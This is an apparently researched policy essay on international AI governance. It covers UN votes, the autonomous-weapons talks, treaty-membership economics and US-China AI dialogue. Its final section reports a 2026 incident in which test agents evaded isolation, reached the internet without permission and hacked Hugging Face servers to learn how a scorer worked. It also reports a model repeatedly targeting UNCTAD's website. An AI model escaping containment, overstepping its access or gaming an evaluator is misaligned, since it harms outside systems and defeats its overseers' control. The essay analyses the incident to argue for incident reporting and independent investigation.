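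The opponents gave different reasons. According to EconoTimes, the United States complained that the draft favoured particular technologies and approaches. Ireland, speaking for the European Union, said the draft departed from an earlier commitment. It also said Russia was trying to influence a separate UN process on digital policy before governments had discussed the substance. That process was probably the 2027 review of the Global Digital Compact. Canada, speaking also for Australia and New Zealand, called its objections mainly procedural.

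If all 27 EU members voted in line with Ireland's statement, they and the nine other opponents that EconoTimes identifies account for 36 of the 57 votes against the draft. Only two of those 36, the United States and Paraguay, had voted against the Panel's members in February. Most of the known opponents therefore accept that the UN should have a role in AI, but objected to this draft's text, timing or sponsor. The draft probably lost some votes because of Russia's war against Ukraine, whatever its wording.

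Support for the draft was also thinner than Russia suggested. The Group of 77 has more than 130 members, so at least 50 of them did not vote for a text that Russia presented as serving their interests. Mexico voted yes but asked other states to respect the mandates the Assembly had already given the Panel and the Dialogue. Zambia abstained because nobody had secured the money for poorer countries to participate meaningfully in the second Dialogue.

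The split also reflects a wider decline in consensus at the UN. The committee voted on 12 of the 13 texts it approved with the AI draft. The United States opposed the one on dust storms because the text mentioned meetings held in Tehran. The First Committee voted on 49 of its 63 disarmament texts in 2025. States' explanations of their votes are therefore a better guide to how divided they are over AI than the fact that they voted.

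### What each side wants

The United States objects to anything that could grow into central control of AI. When explaining its vote on military AI, it warned of "a global governance regime designed to institute centralized control over a critical technology". In February its delegate called the Panel and the Dialogue a "significant overreach of the UN's mandate and competence", according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel, Names Joint Inspection Unit Members*. She wanted the UN to focus on peace and security, human rights and humanitarian aid, and described AI as a technology that will decide economic and strategic competition.

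The US government has made agreements on AI safety elsewhere. In September 2026 it agreed with China to set up the channel for AI incidents. On 29 September, companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments, with President Trump. Reuters reported on 3 December that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the year. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due by 31 January 2027. The administration now calls all AI "Super Intelligence", so American and UN officials may soon use different words for the same technology. An executive order told federal agencies to use the new name but left the legal definition unchanged, as the law firm Arnold & Porter explained in *What's In A Name?* (2026).

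These positions are more consistent than they look, because in both cases the United States chose its partners and can change course without breaking a treaty. The accord is also fairly close to what Guterres has requested, since outside auditors are a form of independent oversight, although the companies hire them. This suggests that the American government objects more to who would set and supervise the rules than to having rules at all. But other countries have no say in the accord's commitments, which are meant to prevent harm that could reach them, and the administration can drop those commitments whenever it likes.

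China supports a central role for the UN and wants development to count as much as security. When the Assembly appointed the Panel's members, China asked them to reflect the needs of countries at different stages of development in both their methods and their reports. But China's support for the UN has not always extended to strict limits. It abstained on the 2025 resolution on autonomous weapons and did not sign the ministers' statement on severe risks in Seoul. It is also promoting its own new AI organisation.

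Russia wants governments to lead the discussion, which it wants held at the UN, and to keep control of their own rules. Its draft would have given governments a larger role in judging the work of an expert panel and an open forum. It has opposed international limits on military AI, which could restrict its own armed forces. Few of the leading AI companies are Russian, so Russia is less exposed to criticism of how concentrated the technology is.

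The European Union values the Panel's independence and wants groups other than governments to take part in the Dialogue. Fifteen other countries, including Australia, Canada, Israel and the Republic of Korea, joined its statement welcoming the Panel. Many of the rules the EU would like other countries to adopt already apply at home under its AI Act, so a similar international rule would cost its companies little and might burden their competitors. EU members are less united on military matters. France voted against the resolution on AI and nuclear weapons, but most EU members did not oppose it.

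The Group of 77 is mainly concerned with who decides and who benefits. According to the United Nations, Iraq's delegate told the Assembly on the group's behalf in August 2025 that AI's benefits depend on fair access. In February 2026 Uruguay, also speaking for the group, called for international frameworks that "guarantee the fair inclusion of developing countries", and regretted that anyone had asked for a vote. Its members do not always vote together. Paraguay opposed the Panel's appointment, and Tunisia abstained.

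The United Kingdom supports UN work on AI if it is independent and rigorous. It urged the Panel's members to agree on how they would write reports, use evidence and handle differences of opinion, and to publish these procedures. This was good advice, since the Panel's first report said little about how its members disagreed on loss of control. The British government also wants the UN to act by consensus, and treated the November vote as proof that the Russian text lacked consensus. By that standard, the United States could deprive any AI text of legitimacy by asking for a vote and voting against the text.

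### Forum, priorities, weapons and money

Governments often argue about several questions at once, and agreeing on one would not settle the others. One dispute is whether the UN is the right forum. The American objection is broad and extends beyond AI. At the November meeting, the United States also said that some trade discussions belonged in other forums, such as the World Trade Organization. Canada and the EU have a narrower complaint, about which UN process should handle a question and when. Diplomats could resolve that by changing the timetable, but this would not satisfy the United States.

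States also disagree about whether safety or access should come first. In many cases they could have both, since training a regulator's staff helps a country to use AI and to check it. The two goals conflict when access means giving more people the technology itself. Open models help a government avoid depending on a foreign supplier, but the Scientific Panel found that developers have almost no ability to prevent misuse once they publish a model's weights. The attention to open-source technology in Russia's draft therefore concerned safety as well as development. American restrictions on chip exports raise the same conflict, because the United States defends them as a security measure, while countries that cannot buy the chips lose access to computing power.

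States disagree about military AI, so they discuss it separately, in the Assembly's First Committee. The Panel, the Dialogue and Russia's draft all leave it out, which makes them easier to accept. The opponents in the First Committee are different. France and the United Kingdom, which both support the Panel, voted with Russia and the United States against the text on nuclear weapons. Every state that voted for the text demanded that humans keep control and oversight of the systems used to command these weapons.

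The votes against the resolution are surprising because France, the United Kingdom and the United States had jointly promised in 2022 to keep humans in control of decisions to use nuclear weapons. The leaders of the United States and China reached a similar understanding in 2024. Some of the opposition may have arisen because the resolution covered command, control and communications as a whole, which is much broader than the decision to launch. Nuclear powers also tend to resist texts in which states without nuclear weapons tell them how to manage theirs. A few governments can therefore agree on a principle and still vote against an Assembly resolution that contains it.

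A majority of states has the least power over disputes about money. Once the Assembly puts a cost into the UN's budget, each member must pay its share. The United States has the largest share, 22% of the regular budget, and wants the UN to do less on AI. The penalty for not paying is weak, since a state loses its vote in the Assembly only when its debt reaches the amount it owed for the previous two full years. Voluntary funds, such as the one that helps people from developing countries attend the Dialogue, carry no penalty for not paying. Zambia's complaint was about this voluntary funding.

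In principle, states could trade concessions across these disputes. The nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty combined a promise not to acquire nuclear weapons with access to civilian nuclear technology. An AI agreement could similarly offer poorer countries computing power and training in return for common safety rules. But the countries with the most to offer would have to pay for this help, and the United States, which has most of the computing power, rejects the forum in which the Group of 77 wants to negotiate.

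### How one state can hold up 127 others

The talks on autonomous weapons are the clearest example of how consensus rules can block an AI agreement. These weapons can identify, select and attack a target without human intervention. States have discussed them for more than ten years under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty with 128 parties that restricts weapons such as landmines and blinding lasers. All 128 must accept a decision, so any one of them can stop it.

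A group of government experts, open to all the parties, did the preparatory work. Its instructions were to formulate "by consensus" the elements of an instrument, "without prejudging its nature" (CCW, 2025), so the experts could discuss what rules might contain but could not decide whether they would be binding. They also worked on the understanding that "nothing has reached consensus until everything has reached consensus" (GGE on LAWS, *Rolling text*, 2025). This rule makes it safer for a government to accept a paragraph provisionally, because it can withdraw its acceptance if it dislikes the final package, but it also lets a government reopen a paragraph that the others thought was settled.

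On 4 September 2026 the experts adopted their final report by consensus, according to a United Nations transcript. The report included a shared definition of lethal autonomous weapons, which Geo News' *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026) called a first step towards talks on a possible treaty. The parties then met in Geneva from 16 November for a review conference, which could have started those talks.

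Russia held up the agenda at the start of the conference in a dispute over the rights of observers, according to Arete News' *Russia stalls talks as countries push for autonomous weapons treaty* (2026). Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama led the states that wanted a binding protocol. Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states that supported or were open to negotiating a binding instrument, as cited in Jurist's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026).

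*Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) describes how the proposed mandate changed over the following days. Løvold works for Lex International, which wants a treaty, and some of his account comes from what delegates said in the corridors.

| Stage | What the parties would agree to do |
|---|---|
| Early in the week | Negotiate a legally binding protocol by 2028 |
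| Thursday evening | The same, but with the main words in square brackets, which mark disputed text |
| Friday afternoon | Negotiate a "framework protocol" that would mainly specify and codify existing law |
| Friday night | Work on an instrument with binding and non-binding provisions, presumed to be a protocol |
| Later that night | Work on an instrument with binding and non-binding elements, with no such presumption |
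| About 2:00 on Saturday | Negotiate an instrument by consensus, "including prohibitions and restrictions" |
| By 3:30 | "Elaborate" an instrument by consensus |

Russia reportedly refused to accept either the word "negotiate" or any mention of prohibitions. Its head of delegation reportedly said that Moscow had given him no instructions to accept negotiations of any kind. The experts will draft an instrument in 2027 and 2028. The parties will decide only afterwards whether it should be binding, and any of them can block that decision too.

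The majority wanted a result and had to keep offering concessions to get one. The states that opposed new rules could let the conference fail, because then there would be none. The Straits Times' *Thorny UN talks on regulating 'killer robots' drag past deadline* (2026) names the United States, Russia and Israel, all large arms producers, among those opposed to binding rules. On the last day, Brazil's ambassador, Frederico Meyer, said that states could not leave "with empty hands". A delegation that heard this would have known it could hold out for more.

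Opponents of a binding text want different things. The United States preferred voluntary norms, according to Jurist, while Russia argued that the existing laws of war already cover autonomous weapons. Because decisions required consensus, they could block a binding text without agreeing on an alternative. CNA's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) attributes the weak outcome to opposition from both countries.

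The Swiss government, whose ambassador chaired the conference, called the new mandate "a significant step forward" (quoted in Ziegler, 2026, *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus*). The International Committee of the Red Cross regretted the lack of a clear mandate to negotiate binding rules. The Swiss view has some merit. Russia and the United States both voted against the Assembly's resolution on these weapons in 2025, but a year later they accepted a shared definition and two more years of drafting, which is further than the Assembly's votes have brought either of them. Yet after more than a decade of talks, the parties still have not decided whether they are writing binding law, and armies have already used AI-assisted weapons in Ukraine, Sudan and the Middle East.

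Governments could use the same tactics under a similar mandate on frontier AI. The Global Dialogue's co-chairs must find "common understandings" among governments by May 2027, but a government that doesn't want any can agree only to further discussion.

### What happens when the majority votes anyway

Some campaigners now want to move the talks on autonomous weapons out of the convention. Governments have done this with other arms treaties. In 1996, India blocked the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty in the Conference on Disarmament, which works by consensus, so the General Assembly adopted it instead, by 158 votes to 3. The treaty is still not in force because several of the 44 states that must ratify it, including India, China and the United States, have not done so. Two later treaties adopted by vote entered into force, but without some of the states that mattered most.

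The Arms Trade Treaty sets common rules for exporting conventional weapons. A state that joins must refuse a sale if it knows the buyer would use the arms for genocide, crimes against humanity or certain war crimes. The United States had supported talks on condition that they worked by consensus. One conference failed in July 2012, and Iran, North Korea and Syria blocked the text at a second in March 2013. The treaty's supporters took the same text to the General Assembly, which adopted it five days later by 154 votes to 3, with 23 abstentions. The treaty entered into force in December 2014 and has more than 110 parties.

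Several of the largest arms exporters have not joined the Arms Trade Treaty. Russia abstained in the 2013 vote and has stayed out, as has India, one of the biggest importers. The United States, the world's largest exporter, voted for the treaty and signed it, but the Senate never approved it, and in 2019 Trump announced that the country would not join. Adopting the treaty by vote did not keep the United States out, since American diplomats had supported the text. China abstained in 2013 but joined in 2020, so a state that stays out at first may still join later.

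The nuclear ban treaty was negotiated without any of the nine nuclear-armed states, and none has joined since. In December 2016 the UN General Assembly called for negotiations on a full prohibition of nuclear weapons, under rules that allowed a vote. The conference adopted the treaty in July 2017 by 122 votes to 1, with the Netherlands against and Singapore abstaining. By October 2025 it had 95 signatories and 74 parties, according to the United Nations. That year, 45 states voted against a General Assembly resolution calling on other states to join.

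Supporters of the ban argue that it stigmatises nuclear weapons and gives banks a reason not to finance the companies that make them. These effects are possible but hard to measure. The treaty has not eliminated any warheads, because no nuclear-armed state has joined it.

The two treaties differ in how much they depend on the states that stayed out. The Arms Trade Treaty can still work in part without Russia, because a party that refuses an unlawful sale removes at least one supplier. The nuclear ban depends on the states that own the weapons. Rules on how police forces or hospitals use AI would be closer to the Arms Trade Treaty, since each country that applied them would protect its own people. A limit on training frontier models would resemble the nuclear ban if the United States and China refused to join. The Assembly could adopt it quickly and by a large majority, but the companies it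 was meant to restrain could keep training those models.

A treaty on autonomous weapons would fall between these two cases. Its members would give up such weapons and could refuse to make parts for others, but Russia, Israel and the United States could keep building them. Supporters would also have to keep members from leaving during a war. Governments negotiated the 1997 ban on anti-personnel landmines outside the convention, after consensus there had produced only weak limits. Most countries joined the ban, but the United States, Russia and China did not, and by late 2025 several members were planning to leave.

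## Do all states need to be at the table?

A small-group agreement would be the reverse of the nuclear ban treaty. It would start with the few states that control most of a technology and leave nearly everyone else out. For frontier AI, the United States and China might be enough to begin with, because so much of the world's computing power is there.

### Where the computing power is

In Geneva, Paula Bogantes Zamora put the United States' share of computing power at 75% and China's at 15%. These figures almost certainly come from *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz, Sanders and colleagues, 2025), which gave the same percentages fifteen months earlier. Pilz and colleagues searched company announcements, existing lists and other public records for sites able to train large AI models. They counted a site if, when it opened, it had at least 1% of the performance of the world's leading system.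 To compare countries, they added up the performance of 470 sites as of March 2025.

On these figures, a treaty without the United States would cover at most a quarter of the computing power. The two countries together account for 90%, so a treaty that neither joined would cover at most a tenth, even if all the other 191 UN members joined.

These shares are uncertain because the data behind them cover only 10–20% of the world's AI supercomputing capacity, by Pilz and colleagues' estimate. If the true figure is 15%, the American sites in the data hold about 11% of world capacity. The shares assume that the missing sites are spread across countries in a similar way, and the researchers think the distribution in their data is broadly representative. They know little about Google's own chips, which the company uses internally and rarely publicises, so they may have underestimated the American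 share.

The figures also show where the machines are, not who uses them. A company in one country can rent chips in another through a cloud service, so a treaty would have to specify whether it covers a state's territory, its companies or both. The data are also 21 months old. The performance of leading systems had been doubling every nine months. At that pace they would be about five times as powerful today, so country shares could have shifted a good deal. But even if the American share had fallen to half, a treaty without the United States would leave out half of the world's capacity.

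### Why large treaties tend to lose members

These shares show whose participation matters, but not whether those states would want to take part. The economist Scott Barrett studied that question in the 1990s for environmental treaties, where each country benefits from the others' efforts even if it makes none itself. AI safety is partly like this. If American developers test their models more carefully, people are safer everywhere, even in countries with no AI rules.

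A simple version of Barrett's model has ten identical states, each of which can act or do nothing. A state that acts loses 1, but every state, including those that do nothing, gains 0.3 for each state that acts. A state that acted alone would lose 1 and gain only 0.3, so none acts, and all ten end up with 0. If all ten acted, each would gain 3 and lose 1, ending up with 2.

A treaty lets its members decide together, and they act only if acting leaves them better off.

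| Members | Do they act? | Each member ends up with | Each outsider ends up with |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | No, because each would gain 0.9 and pay 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | Yes | 0.2 | 1.2 |
| 5 | Yes | 0.5 | 1.5 |
| 10 | Yes | 2.0 | – |

The treaty settles at four members. If one of the four left, acting would no longer be worthwhile for the other three, so they would stop. The state that left would then get 0 instead of 0.2, so it stays. A fifth member would get 0.5, but 1.2 if it left, because the other four would keep acting. Six states therefore stay out and do better than the four that joined. Together the ten get 8, out of a possible 20.

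Higher stakes make this worse. If each state's action were worth 0.6 to every state instead of 0.3, two members would be enough to make acting worthwhile. The treaty would shrink to two members, and the ten states together would gain 10 out of a possible 50. All ten would join if the benefit were only 0.11, but each would then gain just 0.1 from the treaty. Barrett concluded that treaties of this kind attract wide membership mainly when they achieve little. The 89 states that endorsed the New Delhi declaration are an extreme case, since endorsing it required nothing of them.

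Members can change the result by penalizing states that stay out. In the first example, a state that leaves a treaty of five or more saves 1 and loses 0.3, so it gains 0.7. Trade restrictions that reduced an outsider's payoff by more than 0.7 would keep all ten states in. Barrett partly attributed the success of the Montreal Protocol on ozone to such restrictions, and Trager and co-authors want to use trade similarly for AI. Payments can also persuade states to join. In 1990 governments agreed on a fund to help developing countries replace the chemicals that destroy ozone. China joined the protocol in 1991 and India in 1992.

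### How AI differs from the model

The ten states in Barrett's model are identical, but real states are very unequal in AI. If the costs and effects of acting followed states' shares of computing power, the United States would bear 7.5 of the total cost of 10. If every state acted, each would gain 3, so the United States would lose 4.5 overall. Eight small states with a tenth of the computing power between them would each bear about 0.13 for the same gain. States with little computing power can therefore favour strict limits more easily. The United States would accept such a deal only if it expected to suffer much more than others from an AI disaster, or if it got something else in return.

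Inequality can also discourage states from leaving a treaty. The fifth member of Barrett's treaty can leave and still benefit because the other four will keep complying. If the United States or China left a two-member treaty on frontier AI, the other would probably stop complying, so the state that left could not count on benefiting from the other's restraint.

The model also assumes that each careful state adds the same amount of safety. For some AI risks, the least careful developer able to build a dangerous system may determine how safe everyone is. If one company publishes the weights of a model that can help people make a pathogen, other companies' caution does little to contain the danger. In the model, the benefit of 3 would then come only if every capable state acted. A state that left would save 1 and lose 3, so it would have no reason to leave unless it doubted that all the others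 would act, in which case it would have no reason to act either. This makes verification more valuable than it is in Barrett's model, where states leave because they trust the others to carry on.

The race between developers weakens that reassurance, because a state that secretly broke the agreement might also pull ahead of its rival. Cooperation is worth 2 to each state in the example, so a government that valued the lead at more than 2 would cheat even though cheating made everyone less safe.

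An agreement that leaves out some states would still help with dangers that don't depend on the least careful developer. For example, one company's failures led to the break-in at Hugging Face, and each additional developer with better security makes another such accident less likely. When a danger does depend on the least careful developer, an agreement needs every state whose developers could build a system that poses it. Few states have such developers now, but the number will grow as dangerous abilities become cheaper to reproduce.

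### What the United States and China have agreed

Those two governments held their first dialogue on AI in September 2026, as part of trade talks in the United States, China's commerce ministry said (Global Times, *China, US hold first dialogue on AI*, 2026). Presidents Trump and Xi then met in Washington. On 26 September both sides announced a channel for AI-related incidents and a continuing dialogue on the technology's risks and benefits, with the next meeting in November, ABC News reported. They also agreed to sign a memorandum on crisis communications between their armed forces.

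The United States and China used different names for their AI dialogue. The White House called it the "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" and said both sides had agreed to use "Super Intelligence" as the term for AI (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). China's foreign ministry called it the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue".

The American plans came mostly from Scott Bessent, the Treasury secretary. Before travelling to China in November, he said the dialogue would include sharing testing methods and the channel would let either government alert the other to a serious incident, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). He also expected to discuss pre-release checks on advanced systems and human authority over important decisions. China's public summary mentioned neither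 subject. As of 17 November, the governments had not said who would staff the channel, which incidents they would report or what should happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). The article cites Christopher LaRoche, who warned that without shared criteria one side could mistake a technical failure for an attack.

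Public reports do not show whether the November round took place. Trump and Xi met for about an hour in Shenzhen on 19 November, during a summit of Asia-Pacific leaders. According to the official Chinese account, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), Xi urged the two countries to coordinate against AI's safety risks and keep AI under human control. The account does not mention a meeting of the dialogue. Five days later, Abiri (2026) wrote in the Chinese outlet Caixin that the next round was still due that month, and wanted it to address what developers must do before they release a system.

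Trump and Xi may also have agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI. Bessent said on 20 November that both leaders wanted this (AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026)). Such an agreement would go well beyond the two countries' 2024 understanding, which covered only nuclear weapons. But the Chinese account does not mention it, and neither side had explained by 28 November how it would work (Udinmwen's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026)).

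So far, the two governments have moved quickly but agreed on little that would change what a developer does. The dispute over American restrictions on AI chips continues (Ng, 2026, *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*), and the two presidents were expected to meet again in Miami in December. Even a channel with no agreed threshold could be useful if officials use it often enough to get to know each other. Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026), in *Before the first AI crisis*, therefore call for a "habit of talking". Kyle Chan of Brookings, quoted by EconoTimes, suggests starting with non-sensitive technical information, though he warns that distrust could hinder this.

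When a journalist asked whether these talks would be a sufficient framework for governing AI globally, a Chinese foreign ministry spokesperson said China wanted the UN to be the main channel, according to Xinhua's *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue* (2026).

### Groups built around one side

Most other small groups include only one of the two leading AI powers. The G7's members are Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, the United Kingdom and the United States, and the European Union also takes part. In 2023 the G7 started the Hiroshima AI Process, which produced its code of conduct for developers. A wider "friends group" began in 2024 with 49 countries and regions. Developers can report publicly on how they follow the code, and about twenty companies and other organisations did so in the first round in 2025. Nobody inspects these organisations,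 but they all answer the same questions, so outsiders can compare their answers.

The OECD, an organisation of 38 mostly rich countries, collects those reports. It also tracks AI incidents and national policies. It adopted principles on AI in 2019 and updated them in 2024, by which time 47 governments, counting the EU as one, had signed up to them. Yoichi Iida, the Japanese adviser who spoke in Geneva, said Japan had based its domestic guidelines and national AI law on the principles, according to the United Nations transcript.

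A text can spread beyond the group that wrote it, as the OECD's texts on AI have. The G20, which includes China, Russia and India, drew on the OECD's principles for its own in 2019. The EU's AI Act and the Council of Europe convention both use a definition of an AI system that closely follows the OECD's. Countries found it easier to copy a good definition than to negotiate a new one, but they might be less willing to copy a limit on their own developers.

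China has proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization, which Premier Li Qiang announced in Shanghai in July 2025, with that city as the likely headquarters. China said that any interested country could join and paid particular attention to developing countries. The organization would promote cooperation on innovation, help poorer countries benefit from AI, and coordinate national strategies, rules and technical standards. The plan did not include inspecting developers or limiting what they build. The organization could give poorer countries an alternative source of training and technology, but on frontier safety it would add little to the UN's Dialogue.

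The United States has built a group around AI supply chains, signing a declaration with nine partners in San Francisco in mid-November 2026 under an initiative called Pax Silica. Sputnik's Chinese-language service lists the partners as Australia, India, Israel, Japan, Qatar, Singapore, South Korea, the United Arab Emirates and the United Kingdom. They will protect the goods, software, materials and knowledge that go into AI, along with the ports, energy supplies and communications that support it. They agreed to treat this as a shared endeavour, according to Deccan Chronicle's *India, US, Eight Other Nations Sign Declaration To Secure AI Supply Chains* (2026). The State Department described plans for joint working groups on AI use, supply chains and security.

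The declaration is about securing technology, not making it safer. It could still matter for safety, because any limit on large training runs would depend on tracking chips, and these governments will be used to working together on chips. But the group does not include Taiwan, where most advanced chips come from, or the Netherlands, whose company ASML makes the machines needed to make them. The declaration has also caused diplomatic friction with China. Asked about it on 16 November, a Chinese foreign ministry spokesperson said that countries should not form closed and exclusive circles in AI, according to the Chinese financial outlet Yicai.

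### The case for including everyone

The UN's Advisory Body made the best-known case for wider membership in *Governing AI for Humanity*. It looked at seven international AI initiatives outside the UN: the OECD's principles, the G20's principles, the drafting group for the Council of Europe convention, a declaration by the Global Partnership on AI, a statement by G7 ministers, and the Bletchley and Seoul summit texts. It found that 118 countries (61% of the UN's membership), mostly in the developing world, were party to none of them. Only the G7 countries were party to all seven.

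Speakers have since overstated this finding. In Geneva, Bogantes Zamora said that 118 countries are "not meaningfully engaged" in the main international discussions of AI governance. The original count left out UN bodies and did not measure engagement. All 118 countries could take part in UNESCO's work and vote on the Assembly's resolutions. The count is also from 2024, when at most 75 UN members had joined any of the seven initiatives. At least 14 of the 89 states that have since endorsed the New Delhi declaration must therefore come from the excluded group, and probably many more do. But endorsing a declaration gives a country little influence over AI developers.

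One argument for including every state is fairness. AI systems can harm people in countries that had no part in building them, through cyberattacks, faulty medical translations or a pathogen that spreads across borders. Their governments have a reasonable claim to a say in how much risk others may impose on them. Finlay argued in Geneva that a safety standard "set by a few is not accountable, and it is not safe". The point about accountability is convincing, but a standard set by a few is not always unsafe, since two governments could agree on a very strict one. The safety concern does hold for tests, because a small group might write them mainly in English and miss failures in other languages.

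However, including every state does not mean including every person. In the General Assembly, Tuvalu, with about 10,000 people, has the same vote as India, with more than 1.4 billion. Some governments would also use a seat to protect their own surveillance systems. The fairness argument is therefore stronger for consulting widely and publishing the reasons for decisions than for giving every government a veto.

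The practical reasons for including more states are harder for the leading powers to dismiss. If the computing power needed to reach a given level of ability kept falling at the rate Scher and colleagues estimate, about threefold a year, a state with a hundredth of what today's best models require could match them in a little over four years. A two-country agreement that worked in 2027 might have serious gaps by 2031. Publishing a model's weights spreads its abilities even faster, since using a model takes far less computing power than training one.

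If excluded states see an AI agreement as a way for rich countries to keep the technology to themselves, they may also refuse to apply the rules, or challenge them at the UN as developing countries did over tax.

The strongest counterexample is the Financial Action Task Force, which the G7 created in 1989 to fight money laundering. It has only about 40 members, but more than 200 jurisdictions have committed to its standards, partly because a country on its public lists of countries with weak controls may find it harder to do business with foreign banks. A small group can therefore write rules that nearly everyone accepts, provided it controls something that others need. But the Task Force reported in 2022 that although about three quarters of the countries it had assessed had adopted the required laws, many still applied them poorly.

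The United States and its partners have similar leverage because they could make access to advanced chips and cloud services depend on accepting safety rules. This would probably work for states that want to build large data centres. It would do much less to make a police force pursue a criminal using a model already free to download.

### Which functions need everyone

Applied to the eight functions of an international arrangement, this evidence supports quite different memberships.

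| Function | Who needs to take part |
|---|---|
| Discussion | Every state that wants a say |
| Scientific assessment | Experts and data from every region, but not every government |
| Norm-setting | Every state for rules on using AI. The states with frontier developers for rules on training it |
| Technical standards | A few expert bodies to write them, and regulators everywhere who can apply them |
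| Incident notification | First the states with frontier developers, then any state that an incident could reach |
| Verification | States with very large data centres or advanced chip factories |
| Enforcement | States that control chips, cloud services or large markets. Every state for criminal law |
| Help for poorer states | Donors and the countries that want help |

Discussion should include all states, mainly because including them has little downside. Letting a small state speak does not slow down a negotiation elsewhere. Scientific assessment instead needs a wide range of expertise. For example, a researcher who knows how AI models fail in Tigrinya would add more to an assessment than another government's signature.

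The case for including every state is strongest in criminal law. People who want to use AI to make a biological weapon would need only a capable model and a laboratory, so they could work from any country that does not forbid it or cannot enforce a ban. The Security Council relied on similar reasoning when it placed duties on all states in resolution 1540. Poorer countries would need help to train police and regulators, so capacity-building would be part of enforcement.

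Limits on training frontier models do not yet need every state's agreement. A developer that moved to a country outside the agreement would still need thousands of advanced chips, and members could refuse to supply them. The United States and China are the indispensable members, followed by the places that make the chips. Requiring 193 governments to agree on the wording would add little coverage and let any of them block it. But the membership should not be fixed at the start. The founders could open the agreement to any state on the same terms, and require a state to join before it could buy enough chips for a large training cluster. States would then join when their choices began to affect everyone else, and access to chips would give them a reason to accept inspection. The founders would have to accept inspection too, or the agreement would repeat the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty's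 division between a few privileged powers and the rest.

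## How would each route handle a serious AI incident, and can the routes be combined?

In July 2026, AI agents at one American company broke into the computers of another. No international agreement covered the incident, so it is a good test of what the UN and the summits can do now and what a treaty with inspectors would add.

OpenAI was testing how well several models could exploit software flaws, and some of the tasks were impossible. About 1,200 agents that OpenAI had tried to isolate from one another found a way to exchange messages, according to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). Around 700 of them attacked Hugging Face, mainly to learn how the automatic scorer worked. Between 11 and 13 July they ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers and downloaded four private code repositories. An unreleased research model drove most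 of the activity. Hugging Face announced the breach on 16 July. OpenAI noticed unusual activity on its own systems on 19 July, linked it to the breach the next day and told the public on 21 July. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes the incident as a "warning shot".

### Who would have been told?

Once OpenAI made the connection, it went public within a day, sooner than most reporting laws would require. The harmful delay came earlier. In late May an OpenAI team saw an agent using the message board, and saw agents reaching the internet without permission. On 27 June a security alert led responders to similar behaviour in a hacking test, but the on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the test. On 5 July responders found that agents had taken control of an internal software service. OpenAI blocked the weaknesses it had found and resumed its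 tests on 7 July, according to its technical report. Four days later the agents were inside Hugging Face's systems. A duty to report only serious harm would have applied too late to prevent this.

In its account of its initial response, OpenAI names Hugging Face, outside advisers and a software supplier among those it dealt with, but no government. The OECD's *OpenAI AI Agent Escapes Containment, Hacks Hugging Face in Multi-Day Breach* (2026), an entry in a public incident database, mentions FBI involvement, though an AI system wrote that summary.

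American state law probably did not require a report of the hack. Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, examined laws in California, New York and Illinois, which define a reportable incident the same way. Three of the four categories require actual harm, such as an injury. The fourth covers a model that deceives its developer outside a test designed to elicit the deception, but only if the incident shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. According to Mission Local, a California official told a hearing in August that the hack "did not meet the threshold".

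The EU's rules have a different gap, because the legal duties behind its code of practice begin when a company places a model on the market. The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki* points out that OpenAI never released the model chiefly responsible. The code gives developers five days to report a cybersecurity breach, and even if that deadline had applied from 5 July, it would have expired only a day before the break-in.

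These gaps matter internationally because a government cannot pass on a warning it never receives. Developers do not have to report incidents to any UN office. In September the UN's trade and development agency, UNCTAD, disclosed that OpenAI had told it about a model that had targeted its statistics website more than 16,000 times between April and June. OpenAI told UNCTAD only because the agency had been a target. UNCTAD called for mandatory reporting, according to Arete News' *OpenAI ‘rogue AI’ incident tests safeguards debated at U.N* (2026).

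The summits offered no better channel. In Seoul, companies promised to publish information about their models' risks but set no deadline for reporting an incident. Members of the network of AI safety institutes could have warned one another, but the network did not include China. The United States and China agreed on their own channel for incidents two months after the break-in.

A treaty could set a deadline for reporting a serious AI incident without needing inspectors. After the Chernobyl accident in April 1986, Swedish monitors detected the radiation before the Soviet Union disclosed the accident. States adopted a convention on early notification of nuclear accidents that September, and it entered into force in October.

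The harder task is to define which AI incidents must be reported. The World Health Organization's rules on disease outbreaks offer a useful model. A government asks whether an event is serious, unexpected, likely to spread across borders, or likely to lead to restrictions on travel or trade. If at least two answers are yes, it must notify the organization within 24 hours. Under a similar test, an incident in which agents unexpectedly reached the internet and could attack systems abroad would probably have been reportable by late May, before the agents had harmed anyone.

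### Who could have investigated?

METR's investigation depended on OpenAI's consent. Two METR researchers and a colleague from Redwood Research, another safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI. The company chose the dates they could examine, which excluded the first warning signs in May and the later attack on its own systems. It could also remove non-public information from their report. METR took no fee and praised OpenAI for sharing more than a thousand unredacted transcripts. But it acknowledged making some drafting decisions out of concern that it might discourage other companies from inviting investigators. An investigator with a legal right of entry would have less reason to worry about this.

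METR has since proposed that AI companies log such incidents and submit the worst to deeper investigation, ideally by independent researchers, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*.

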